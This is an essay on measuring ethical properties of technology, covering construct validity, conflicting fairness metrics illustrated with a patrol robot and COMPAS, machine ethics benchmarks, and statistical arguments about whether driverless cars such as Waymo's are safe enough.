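Even height takes some deciding. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, ask whether hair and shoes should count, and whether standing height is the relevant figure for someone who uses a wheelchair. A ruler also gives a slightly different reading each time:

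reading = true height + error

The average of many readings will be close to the true height if the errors are random, but not if they tend to be in the same direction. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, so a researcher who averaged a thousand profiles would overestimate the average height of both sexes and exaggerate the difference between them.

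Social scientists call a property they cannot measure directly, such as fairness or social status, a *construct*. They operationalise it by choosing things they can observe and specifying how these relate to it. Income, for example, is an easy proxy for socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of an artist who earns little and owns a great deal.

Wallach and colleagues divide the task of measuring a concept into four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition, including the observable signs of the concept and how they combine. The third level is the *instruments*, such as instructions for the people who look for those signs, and the fourth is the *measurements* themselves.

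Their example is text in which a chatbot demeans social groups. A researcher might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people, and define demeaning text by patterns like comparing a group to animals or a disease. Annotators then count the patterns, and the researcher adds up the counts. Each step narrows the concept. Even adding the counts assumes that a text with two such comparisons is twice as demeaning as a text with one.

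According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often build an instrument to measure a concept without first defining the concept precisely. As a result, annotators for two widely used tests of stereotyping had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The Metric of Evil had a similar problem, because some raters substituted their own definitions of evil.

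Writing the definition down separately from the scoring software also lets more people dispute it. A disabled person who has never seen the software can point out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". If the software leaves out one of the counts, a programmer can fix the error without asking anyone what "demeaning" means. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which breaks ethical principles down into observables, at least lets critics inspect both the definitions and how they are measured.

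### Checking a fairness score

A measurement should first be *reliable*, meaning that it stays about the same if the property hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score, calculated from his students' test results, rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, though his teaching probably hadn't improved that much.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also examine its construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, all of which can be applied to the taxi service's "fairness" score of 0.55 (other passengers' six-minute wait divided by wheelchair users' eleven-minute wait).

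| Aspect of validity | Question | A way the taxi score could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A service that almost everyone considers unfair gets a perfect 1 |
| Content | Does the score cover what people mean by fairness, and only that? | It ignores fares and refused trips |
| Convergent | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same property? | Services with high scores do badly in a trusted survey of disabled passengers |
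| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other properties? | It mostly reflects how busy the station is |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | It has no relation to how many wheelchair users give up on the service |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the property? | It doesn't change when the company doubles the number of taxis with ramps |
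| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | The company raises the score by making other passengers wait eleven minutes too |

A score's validity is a matter of degree. Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, but they would demand more evidence when the stakes are higher.

Jacobs and Wallach's best example of a metric that replaced a property comes from American healthcare. Some health systems use models to choose patients for programmes of extra help for people with complex needs. Since need is hard to measure, many of these models predict how much a patient's care will cost instead. People who need more care usually cost more, but people who have trouble getting care cost less, however ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black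 and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

This case supports the sceptics, because cost had taken the place of need. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the error through further measurement, by comparing the predictions with data on patients' health that the model had not used. Whether a metric measures a property or replaces it is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one metric to the next.

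### Contested concepts, changing contexts and missing units

Some critics think that ethical metrics fail however carefully they are checked. Their reason may be that people disagree about the concept being measured, that how it applies depends on the context, or that different values have no common unit. These objections are easy to confuse, but they rule out different things.

Jacobs and Wallach explain that fairness is an *essentially contested* concept, because people understand it in several ways that sometimes conflict. *Group fairness* requires a system to treat groups similarly, while *individual fairness* requires it to treat similar people similarly. A taxi company could cut the average wait for wheelchair users to six minutes, the same as for other passengers, and still leave one wheelchair user waiting for an hour every week. The company would achieve group fairness as measured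 by averages, but that passenger would have a legitimate complaint. Individual fairness is also difficult to apply, because somebody has to decide which passengers are similar.

Some social scientists won't measure a contested concept until people agree on one understanding of it. Jacobs and Wallach find this impractical and ask only that researchers state which understanding they used. On their view, the analyst's 0.55 might measure equality in average waits well but fairness in general poorly, so the column needs a narrower heading. While people disagree about what fairness is, an analyst can rank one service as fairer than another only if it does better on every understanding in dispute.

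Dependence on context is less damaging, because a score or a ranking may still be usable in the context where someone has checked it. A five-minute gap in waiting times matters more outside a hospital in January than outside a station café in June, so a threshold that suits one place may be wrong in the other. Wallach and colleagues conclude that researchers must examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. That is expensive, and developers will be tempted to skip it.

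The objection about units is the most philosophical of the three. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things *incommensurable* if no unit can measure the value of both. They are *incomparable* if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. There may be no unit that measures both the value of buying a new car and the value of giving the money to Oxfam, but the gift could still be morally better.

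Incommensurability, in Chang's sense, is the only one of the three objections that rules out a score but still allows a ranking. Chang considers cost-benefit analysis a crude heuristic at best if values are incommensurable. The objection would count against the Metric of Evil and the penalty functions in automated vehicles, which add up different kinds of harm, but not against the transparency levels in IEEE 7001, which rank systems without measuring how far apart they are.

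A ranking can even help decide what is permissible. Reed and Jones suggest adding reference cases to the Metric of Evil. Any action less evil than a clearly permissible one would be permissible, and any action at least as evil as a clearly impermissible one would be impermissible. A city could do something similar with privacy. If residents agree that the cameras on its buses are acceptable, a taxi that films less for the same purpose should be acceptable too. As Reed and Jones say of military ethics, it is hard to find cases that people agree on and that resemble the decision at hand.

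The philosopher Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" in a stronger sense, in which even a ranking is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

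A shopping centre might face such a choice between two plans for a patrol robot. Under plan A, the robot records everyone's face and prevents twelve thefts a month, while under plan B it records nobody and prevents seven. After a long discussion, the local residents judge that neither plan is better. The manufacturer then improves plan A so that it prevents thirteen thefts. If the original plans had been exactly equal, the improved plan A would now be better than plan B, but the residents still judge that neither is better.

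If they are right, no single score can represent the value of these plans, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher, which would imply that the plans are equally good or that one is better. The centre could instead report two figures for each plan, thefts prevented and faces recorded, but these would not determine which plan to choose.

Not everyone accepts this description. Some philosophers think that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so the comparison has no definite answer. Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity. On the first view, the residents merely lack information, and further study might one day justify a single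 score. If "better" is vague, it would be more honest to use a range of weights than a single weight. If the plans are on a par, the residents can still compare them and choose rationally, though not by picking the one with the higher score.

Chang also warns against inferring too much from how hard it is to compare values in the abstract. Even if nobody can say whether privacy matters more than safety, almost anyone could compare a robot that prevents a stabbing by photographing one person's shoes with a robot that films every changing room to recover a stolen umbrella. A city has to choose between particular plans, and some of these will be easy to rank. Things must also be compared in some respect. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, for example, and a developer who claims that one robot is "more ethical" than another has to say in what respect it is better.

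### A patrol robot and two kinds of equality

Even metrics for the same value can conflict. Suppose the shopping centre stations its robot at an exit. When someone sets off the security tag alarm, the robot decides whether to flag them for questioning by a guard. A flag is correct if the person is carrying unpaid goods.

Among people who set off the alarm, half of group A and a fifth of group B are carrying unpaid goods. The difference could have an innocent cause, such as tills often failing to deactivate the tags of a clothing brand popular with group B. The robot seems equally accurate for both groups. In each, 80% of its flags are correct, and it misses 20% of the people with unpaid goods.

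| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who set off the alarm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with unpaid goods | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Innocent people | 500 | 800 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 20% | 5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be questioned as an innocent member of group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this result:

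FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of innocent people whom the robot flags. The *base rate* (p) is the share of the group with unpaid goods. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people with unpaid goods whom the robot misses.

The equation follows from counting correct and wrong flags. In group A, the robot correctly flags 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the group. It makes one wrong flag for every four correct ones, so it wrongly flags 0.1 of the group. Innocent people make up half the group, so the false positive rate is 0.1/0.5 = 0.20. The same steps for group B give 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25/0.8 = 0.05. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, except in trivial or unattainable cases such as a perfect robot that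 never flags an innocent person.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, software used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues had shown that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because Black and white defendants who received it were equally likely to reoffend. The recorded rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. At these rates, if the positive predictive value and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

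Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a disagreement about values, although the two sides argued in statistical terms. Northpointe wanted a score to mean the same thing for everyone, and its critics wanted mistakes to be equally distributed across groups. In the shopping centre, the guard has reason to care about what a score means, and an innocent shopper has reason to care about how mistakes are distributed. The shopkeepers may care most about the people the robot misses.

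The centre can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. It could make the robot more reluctant to flag people in group A, but to reach a false positive rate of 5% with 80% of flags still correct, the robot would have to miss 80% of the people in that group with unpaid goods. Or the centre could have the robot flag more innocent people in group B until their rate also reached 20%. If the robot still caught the same 160 people with unpaid goods, it would make 160 wrong flags, and only half its flags in group B would be correct. This second method would equalise the rates by stopping 120 more innocent people, without benefiting anyone in group A.

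*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar example with simulated risk scores. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates were 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in the other. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raised its false positive rate to 26.9% and also brought the two groups' false negative rates close together. But Chouldechova's equation implies that the share of flags that were correct fell from 68.5% to about 54% in the second group, while it stayed at 73.1% in the first.

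The false positive rate can also be a poor guide to how well a group fares. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) observes that the rate falls if more innocent people are assessed but the same number are detained. Suppose the shopping centre adds a second exit, where another 500 innocent members of group A set off the alarm and the robot flags none of them. The false positive rate for group A drops from 20% to 10%, but the robot still sends the same 100 innocent people for questioning.

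The base rate also has to be measured, and the measurement may be inaccurate. In COMPAS, a defendant counted as reoffending if the police arrested him again within two years, so the count included false arrests and missed undetected crimes. Similarly, if the shopping centre's guards search only the people the robot flags, nobody knows how many of the others had unpaid goods. The centre can't calculate p or the false negative rate without also searching some people the robot would have let go.

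The equation that puts these metrics in conflict applies to any way of sorting people, including a guard's reliance on experience, so the conflict is not a reason to distrust metrics in particular, though people sometimes cite it as one. A manager who writes that the guard "treats everyone fairly" still faces the conflict and may never notice it. The metrics show which kinds of equality are possible and what each would sacrifice, and somebody then has to justify the choice to the people it disadvantages. Parity metrics cannot show whether innocent shoppers should be questioned at all, because a robot that flagged everyone would have the same false positive rate, 100%, in both groups.

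### Benchmarks for machine ethics

Measuring a machine's ethical competence with a benchmark is much harder than measuring fairness with a metric. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan review the attempts so far. Their account of the obstacles is more convincing because they want the field to have shared benchmarks.

One obstacle is that researchers rarely specify which ability they are testing. If someone asks a chatbot to turn a photo of a former partner into pornography, the chatbot makes a moral judgement by identifying the request as wrong and a moral choice by refusing it. Tests of language models mostly examine judgement, but users and bystanders depend on the choice. The drone tested with REBAR had a similar gap between recognising civilians and showing restraint near them.

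A good score for ethical advice doesn't show that a robot can be trusted to act. In one standard dilemma, a diabetic named Hal will die without insulin, and the only supply is in the house of Carla, who is away. A machine could advise Hal on whether to break in, but it would be a different matter for a robot to break in by itself.

Dennis and colleagues also want machines to give reasons for their choices. A person who disagrees with a choice might still consider the machine competent after learning which values it put first. A benchmark that scores only the final answer discards this information, and researchers testing language models have paid little attention to it.

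The most basic obstacle to measuring ethical properties is that people often disagree about the right answer to a moral problem. Researchers can score image recognition by counting correct answers because people usually agree on whether a photograph shows a chair. DailyDilemmas, a benchmark of 1,360 everyday conflicts with no correct answer, instead measures which values a model's answers favor. MoralBench, another benchmark, bases its scores on how human populations answered. A high score shows that a model's answers agree with those people's, but agreement with the majority has often been a poor test of ethics.

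Dennis and colleagues would like benchmarks to allow a range of acceptable answers and perhaps to assess the quality of the machine's reasons. A sceptic could go further than they do and conclude that "percentage correct" is meaningless in ethics, and that every such benchmark measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Allowing a range of answers and assessing reasons seems right to me as a goal for hard dilemmas, but somebody still has to decide which answers are acceptable and which reasons are good.

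Test results can also become outdated, because a company may update a chatbot without changing its name. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date and settings for every test and repeating the tests over time. Researchers have built benchmarks for machines that learn ethical behaviour by trial and error, but Dennis and colleagues know of none that is used outside the team that built it.

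### Failures that a partial test can find

Much of the scepticism about answer keys comes from the study of dilemmas, which philosophers chose because people disagree about them. Dennis and colleagues think that buyers usually care more about basic competence, such as whether a household robot will interrupt its cleaning to stop a child from falling down the stairs. Few people would dispute that it should, and a developer can test whether it does without a theory of ethics.

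A benchmark can reveal some failures without establishing which answers are correct. Morables asks models to choose the moral of each of 709 fables and short stories, and found that even strong models sometimes rejected their own earlier answers when the choice was presented differently. That inconsistency is a failure even if the official moral of the fable is wrong. Correct answers are harder to interpret because many of the fables were probably in the models' training data.

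This suggests that a partial test is usually better evidence of a fault than of ethical competence. A robot that ignores the child on the stairs has a serious defect, but one that stops the child may still film visitors without permission or bully its owner into taking medicine. Even a failure needs checking. If the camera couldn't see the child from where the testers put the robot, the result shows a problem with the robot's vision or with the test, and is weak evidence about its priorities.

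Reed and Jones sensibly argue that even if the Metric of Evil captures only something related to evil, such as intentional harm, it might help commanders who clearly understand its limits. The household robot's developer could apply the same reasoning in an assurance case by reporting that the robot stopped the child in 98 of 100 trials, rather than giving it an ethics score of 98%. A reviewer would then know what to ask about next, starting with the other two trials.

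## Whether a lower total of harm is enough

Driverless cars present a problem similar to the household robot's two failed trials. They may injure fewer people than human drivers do and still injure some people whom a human driver would not have hit. On one view, a regulator should approve them because the total is lower. Critics think it also matters who gets hurt and how the car was driving.

### The case for a positive risk balance

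In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry put the first view into a set of rules, summarised in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). Under rule 2, authorities may license automated systems only if these promise to reduce harm compared with human driving ("a positive balance of risks"). Under rule 3, unavoidable residual risks may be acceptable as long as the balance is positive. The German car industry has since used positive risk balance as its main guide to acceptable safety.

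The rule is attractive because it counts everybody. A pedestrian whom a drowsy driver would have killed has as strong a claim to protection as one whom a robo-taxi kills, even though nobody will ever know who the first pedestrian was.

Judging by total harm also makes delay look worse. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, points out that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, and that deaths accumulate for as long as a useful safety technology goes unused. The researchers work for Waymo, which has published the most driverless mileage, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't change the arithmetic. If automated cars did a tenth of the country's driving with a death rate 10% below the average, they would prevent about 390 deaths a year. A regulator who waited five years for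 something better would have to justify nearly 2,000 preventable deaths.

Scanlon and colleagues compare automated driving with airbags. Airbags had killed an estimated 320 people in the United States by the start of 2009, while frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,457 lives there between 1975 and 2017. A regulator who had insisted on an airbag that never killed anyone would have done a great deal of harm. But critics can also cite this history, because engineers redesigned early airbags to reduce the danger to certain occupants, such as those sitting out of position, even though airbags were already preventing more deaths than they caused.

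Requiring a positive risk balance is more cautious than some arguments for automated driving. A utilitarian might accept extra deaths now if they brought a much safer technology sooner. Rule 2 forbids this trade-off because vehicles must be expected to cause less harm than human drivers before they get a licence. Koopman and Widen suspect that the industry sometimes relies on the long-term utilitarian argument without stating it. They mention the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in 2018, after far fewer miles than human drivers typically cover before a death.

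### Which human driver

Koopman and Widen accept that a positive risk balance is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. They also doubt that it is as easy to calculate as the slogan "safer than a human driver" implies.

A new robo-taxi in fair weather on quiet city streets has little in common with the average American driver, whose car is twelve years old and who sometimes drives on dangerous rural roads, in snow, or drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the turnpike, the safest type. A company that drove only on the turnpike and compared itself with drivers on the most dangerous roads would look about five times as safe, even if it drove no better.

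Comparing a fleet with human drivers in the same city doesn't fully solve the problem. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of San Francisco which found that an automated fleet first drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser districts, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to more than 30% above the average. Using the county average for both periods would have overstated the fleet's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later.

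Better data can correct for differences in streets and weather but can't determine which drivers belong in the baseline. Suppose that drivers in a city cause 10 serious injuries per 10 million miles on average, while sober and attentive ones cause 7. Robo-taxis that cause 8 make the city safer if they replace a typical mix of drivers, but more dangerous if they replace professional taxi drivers who are nearly always sober and attentive. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates because it wants to measure the effect on the status quo. It says nobody publishes the data needed to compare them with taxis or human ride-hailing.

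The car's equipment also complicates the comparison. Koopman and Widen use the term *risk subsidy* for a safety gain from one feature that hides a loss from another. Suppose a fleet of ordinary cars has 100 crashes over some distance. With automatic emergency braking, the fleet would have 80 crashes if people drove and 90 if a computer drove. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement, although the computer driver causes ten more crashes than people would with the same braking system. Something like this may happen in practice. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of an automation feature that needed human supervision had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

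Insurance claims provide a partial test for Waymo's driverless cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study covering 25.3 million miles that compared Waymo's cars with human drivers overall and with people driving the newest generation of cars. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people in the newest cars. If human drivers overall had 100 claims of each kind, these percentages imply that people in the newest cars had about 86 property damage claims and 80 injury claims, and Waymo's cars had 12 and 8. Newer equipment therefore explains only a small part of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, and the results do not cover other companies' vehicles.

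### Who bears the remaining risk

Even a perfect baseline would leave open the question of how harm is distributed. Koopman and Widen quote an example from Goodall in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but Goodall thinks it may still be unacceptable. This is a risk transfer, in which the risk to one group rises while the total falls.

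Someone who cares only about the total can reply that most car occupants are also pedestrians. If the figures are for one year in a country of 100 million people, the average person's yearly risk of dying in a car falls by 10 in a million, and the risk of dying on foot rises by 1 in a million. The overall risk for a person who rides and walks an average amount falls by 9 in a million, so that person would have little reason to object in advance.

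The reply fails for people who rarely travel by car. A man who walks everywhere because he can't afford other transport bears the extra risk and gets none of the reduction. He is in the same position as the taxi drivers in PRAISE, who bear a risk without a benefit. The objection is therefore strongest where the people who bear the extra risk overlap least with those who benefit, and a company could estimate that overlap by surveying how people travel.

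A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles takes a firm position on Goodall's example. According to Koopman and Widen, its first recommendation is that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm to road users falls. Its fifth suggests that the vehicles should also adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk, for instance by giving cyclists more room than the average driver does.

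The first recommendation depends heavily on how "category" is defined. Koopman and Widen's list includes road workers, children, the elderly, people with sensory impairments, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing. With enough categories, one will almost certainly look worse off by chance. If a regulator ran independent tests on 20 groups whose risk had not changed, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%. But very broad categories can hide a group's losses, as they can in PRAISE. Regulators would have to choose the groups beforehand and justify their choice.

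Applied strictly, the recommendation would also block a vehicle that saved 5,000 lives a year but killed one additional motorcyclist, which few people would want. A more workable reading is that the manufacturer must look for a better design if risk rises for any group. In Goodall's example, the car might avoid 80 of the 100 extra pedestrian deaths by slowing down near crossings. The slower car would be a third option, which may be better than both the original design and human drivers. Rule 3 of the German commission seems to allow for this, since it excuses only risks that the technology cannot avoid, so a positive balance alone does not satisfy it.

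Risk can also shift from one period or part of a city to another. Testing an immature vehicle endangers current road users to benefit future ones. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen describe 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department said robo-taxis interfered with emergency work. Eleven occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This is probably partly because firefighters are called there so often, so the count doesn't show that the taxis behaved worse there. But it suggests that the district's residents are among the most likely to be waiting for help when a stationary taxi blocks a fire engine.

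A designer may also transfer risk on purpose. In rule 9, the German commission rejects offsetting one life against another in an unavoidable crash, and says that people who have no part in automated travel must not be sacrificed for those who do. Koopman and Widen suggest a constraint that fits this rule. Once the car predicts that it will harm someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. It may not swerve from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. This constraint would lose some lives that minimizing total deaths would save, and the commission concedes that reducing the number of innocent victims may sometimes be justifiable.

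### Careless driving and the six criteria

Some of Koopman and Widen's objections concern how automated vehicles drive. They imagine vehicles that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a vehicle rolling through a stop sign. Courts would not excuse a human driver who did this, even one with an otherwise perfect record. Koopman and Widen think a computer driver should meet the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible, and that a good average should not excuse running a red light.

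This argument is convincing about liability, but less so about approval. A regulator could license the vehicles because they save lives and still let each victim's family sue. The argument bears on approval mainly because a rolling stop is usually avoidable. American regulators have treated it as avoidable. Tesla had to recall vehicles whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and the recall did not depend on how many crashes the vehicles had overall.

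Counting only at-fault crashes can distort the figures in the other direction. If robo-taxis brake for no visible reason, other drivers will run into them from behind, and the law will usually blame the other drivers. A fleet could double the number of rear-end crashes without being at fault in any. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to show an improvement both in the crashes they cause and in all crashes. They would also judge computer drivers on how well they respond to other people's mistakes, since much of road safety depends on drivers making up for one another's errors.

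Koopman and Widen combine these concerns into six criteria that a vehicle should meet at the same time:

- It has a positive risk balance in comparable conditions.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.
- It does not drive negligently.
- Its developer follows the industry's own safety standards.
- Its individual features satisfy regulators, however good the overall record is.
- Its developer deals with concerns about ethics and equity.

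Following a standard matters mainly as evidence, because a regulator needs some reason to expect a new vehicle's death rate to be low before it has driven the very long distance needed to measure that rate. The criteria about risk transfer and equity would still matter if the death rate were known exactly.

A defender of positive risk balance will object that each added condition takes time to meet, and that people die in the meantime. Koopman and Widen answer mostly by predicting that the public will reject vehicles that do badly on the other criteria, so an industry that thinks only of the total will lose the trust it needs. Their examples are largely hypothetical, but recent history gives them some support. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say in *Rise of the machines* that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down two driverless programmes, Uber's after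 the death in 2018 and Cruise's after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. But the public might be wrong to react this way, and predicting that people will object doesn't give them a reason to object, although the man who only walks does have one.

### What miles without a death can show

Deaths are what people care about most, and they are so rare per mile that a small fleet tells us almost nothing about them. The calculation is short. Suppose a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently. The probability of having none in *n* miles is

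P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Then rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

Koopman and Widen give the American rate as roughly one death per 74 million miles. For 3/n to be no higher than this, n must be at least 222 million miles (3 × 74 million) without a death. In Britain, where they put the rate at one death per 192 million miles, a fleet would need 576 million miles. If one person dies, the American requirement rises to about 351 million.

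Even a fleet that was truly twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 222 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. Failing to prove safety over that distance is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver from 2021 to 2024, and Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for those years. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the death rate at one per 17 million miles, more than four times the human rate. The human drivers in the same study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would bring 1.1 involvements on average, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of no fatal crash.

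The formula also assumes that r stays the same, but companies often change their software. And it assumes that crashes are independent of one another, which may be badly wrong when every car runs the same software. One faulty update, or a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, could cause several deadly crashes in an afternoon after hundreds of millions of uneventful miles.

Injuries are common enough to give an answer much sooner than deaths can. But they may not predict deaths, because a fleet could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions and still have an unusual weakness at high speed. Koopman and Widen regard such predictions as unproven until the fleet has driven enough miles to test them.

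### What the robotaxi records show

Teoh and colleagues made the largest independent comparison so far, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published as a preprint in July 2026. They first had to make the records comparable, because American rules until 2025 required robo-taxi companies to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The three researchers read 736 crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

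On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes that injured or killed someone were 81% less frequent. The improvement ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate but was based on only two crashes.

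Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also hit them from behind 40% less often, although the interval for that estimate, a rate ratio of 0.35 to 1.03, just includes no difference. These results do not support the fear that robo-taxis would attract rear-end crashes.

Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it cannot be used for the 3/n test, even though the distance now exceeds 222 million miles.

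Some of Waymo's choices favour its cars. It adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. Scanlon and colleagues know of no other company that does, so the records show very little about how often other companies' driverless cars crash.

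For risk transfer, the relevant figures are those for people outside the car. A ratio below 1 means that Waymo's cars had fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

| Road user | Police-reportable crashes, 50 million miles (Teoh and colleagues) | Ratio to human rate (95% interval) | Injury crashes, 271 million miles (Waymo) | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 7 | 93 |
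| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 9 | 65 |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 8 | 43 |

The independent study doesn't show whether risk has moved to any of these groups, because all three intervals include 1. Its 19% increase for cyclists is based on few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 2.5 such crashes over the same distance, and one fewer crash involving the autonomous vehicles would have turned the increase into a 21% reduction.

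Waymo's figures are much more informative. If the crashes follow the same kind of statistics as in the 3/n calculation, and the human figures are treated as exact, the 95% intervals for the ratios are about 0.03 to 0.16 for pedestrians, 0.06 to 0.26 for cyclists and 0.08 to 0.37 for motorcyclists. All three groups appear to be much safer around these cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists.

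The two intervals for cyclists, 0.38 to 3.69 and 0.06 to 0.26, don't overlap, but the studies could both be right because their methods differ. One counts all crashes that a reasonable person would report, and the other counts only those with injuries. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues use whole urban areas, including suburbs where there may be few cyclists. An independent team could repeat the breakdown on the full 271 million miles, which would probably do more to resolve the difference than further argument about method.

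So Waymo's record doesn't support the version of the objection in Goodall's example, in which making car occupants safer means more harm to pedestrians. The data are less useful for other groups, because neither source separates out children, wheelchair users, road workers or people with darker skin, and crash reports often lack the information needed to do so. The crash figures also leave out anyone whose ambulance arrives late because a robo-taxi has stopped in its way.

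Per-mile totals hide another possible transfer of harm. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from all American operators. Of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. But the car was empty in 52% of the driverless crashes. When someone was inside, 44% of crashes caused an injury, and Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity to the empty cars.

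A crash injures fewer people when the car is empty, and it is fair to count this as a benefit. But it doesn't help a pedestrian the car hits, and empty trips add to the traffic that pedestrians have to deal with. Suppose a taxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger and has 0.32 times the human crash rate per mile. Its crash rate per passenger mile is then 0.64 times that of a private car that makes no empty trips, which is a reduction of 36% rather than 68%. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the taxi may be the more dangerous choice, since public transport is much safer than private cars.

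### How safe people want the vehicles to be

Survey evidence suggests that people want more than a slightly better driver. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but that it would have to be about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. By contrast, they describe a widely cited 2017 report as arguing, in effect, for deploying vehicles that are 10% better than human drivers.

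A 68% reduction in crashes makes Waymo's cars about 3 times as safe as human drivers, an 82% reduction in injury crashes about 5.6 times, and a 95% reduction in serious ones about 19 times. Whether the cars are tolerable by the survey's standard therefore depends on which crashes one counts, and none of these figures is close to a hundred times as safe. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 22 billion miles without a death to show that its fleet was a hundred times as safe with respect to deaths.

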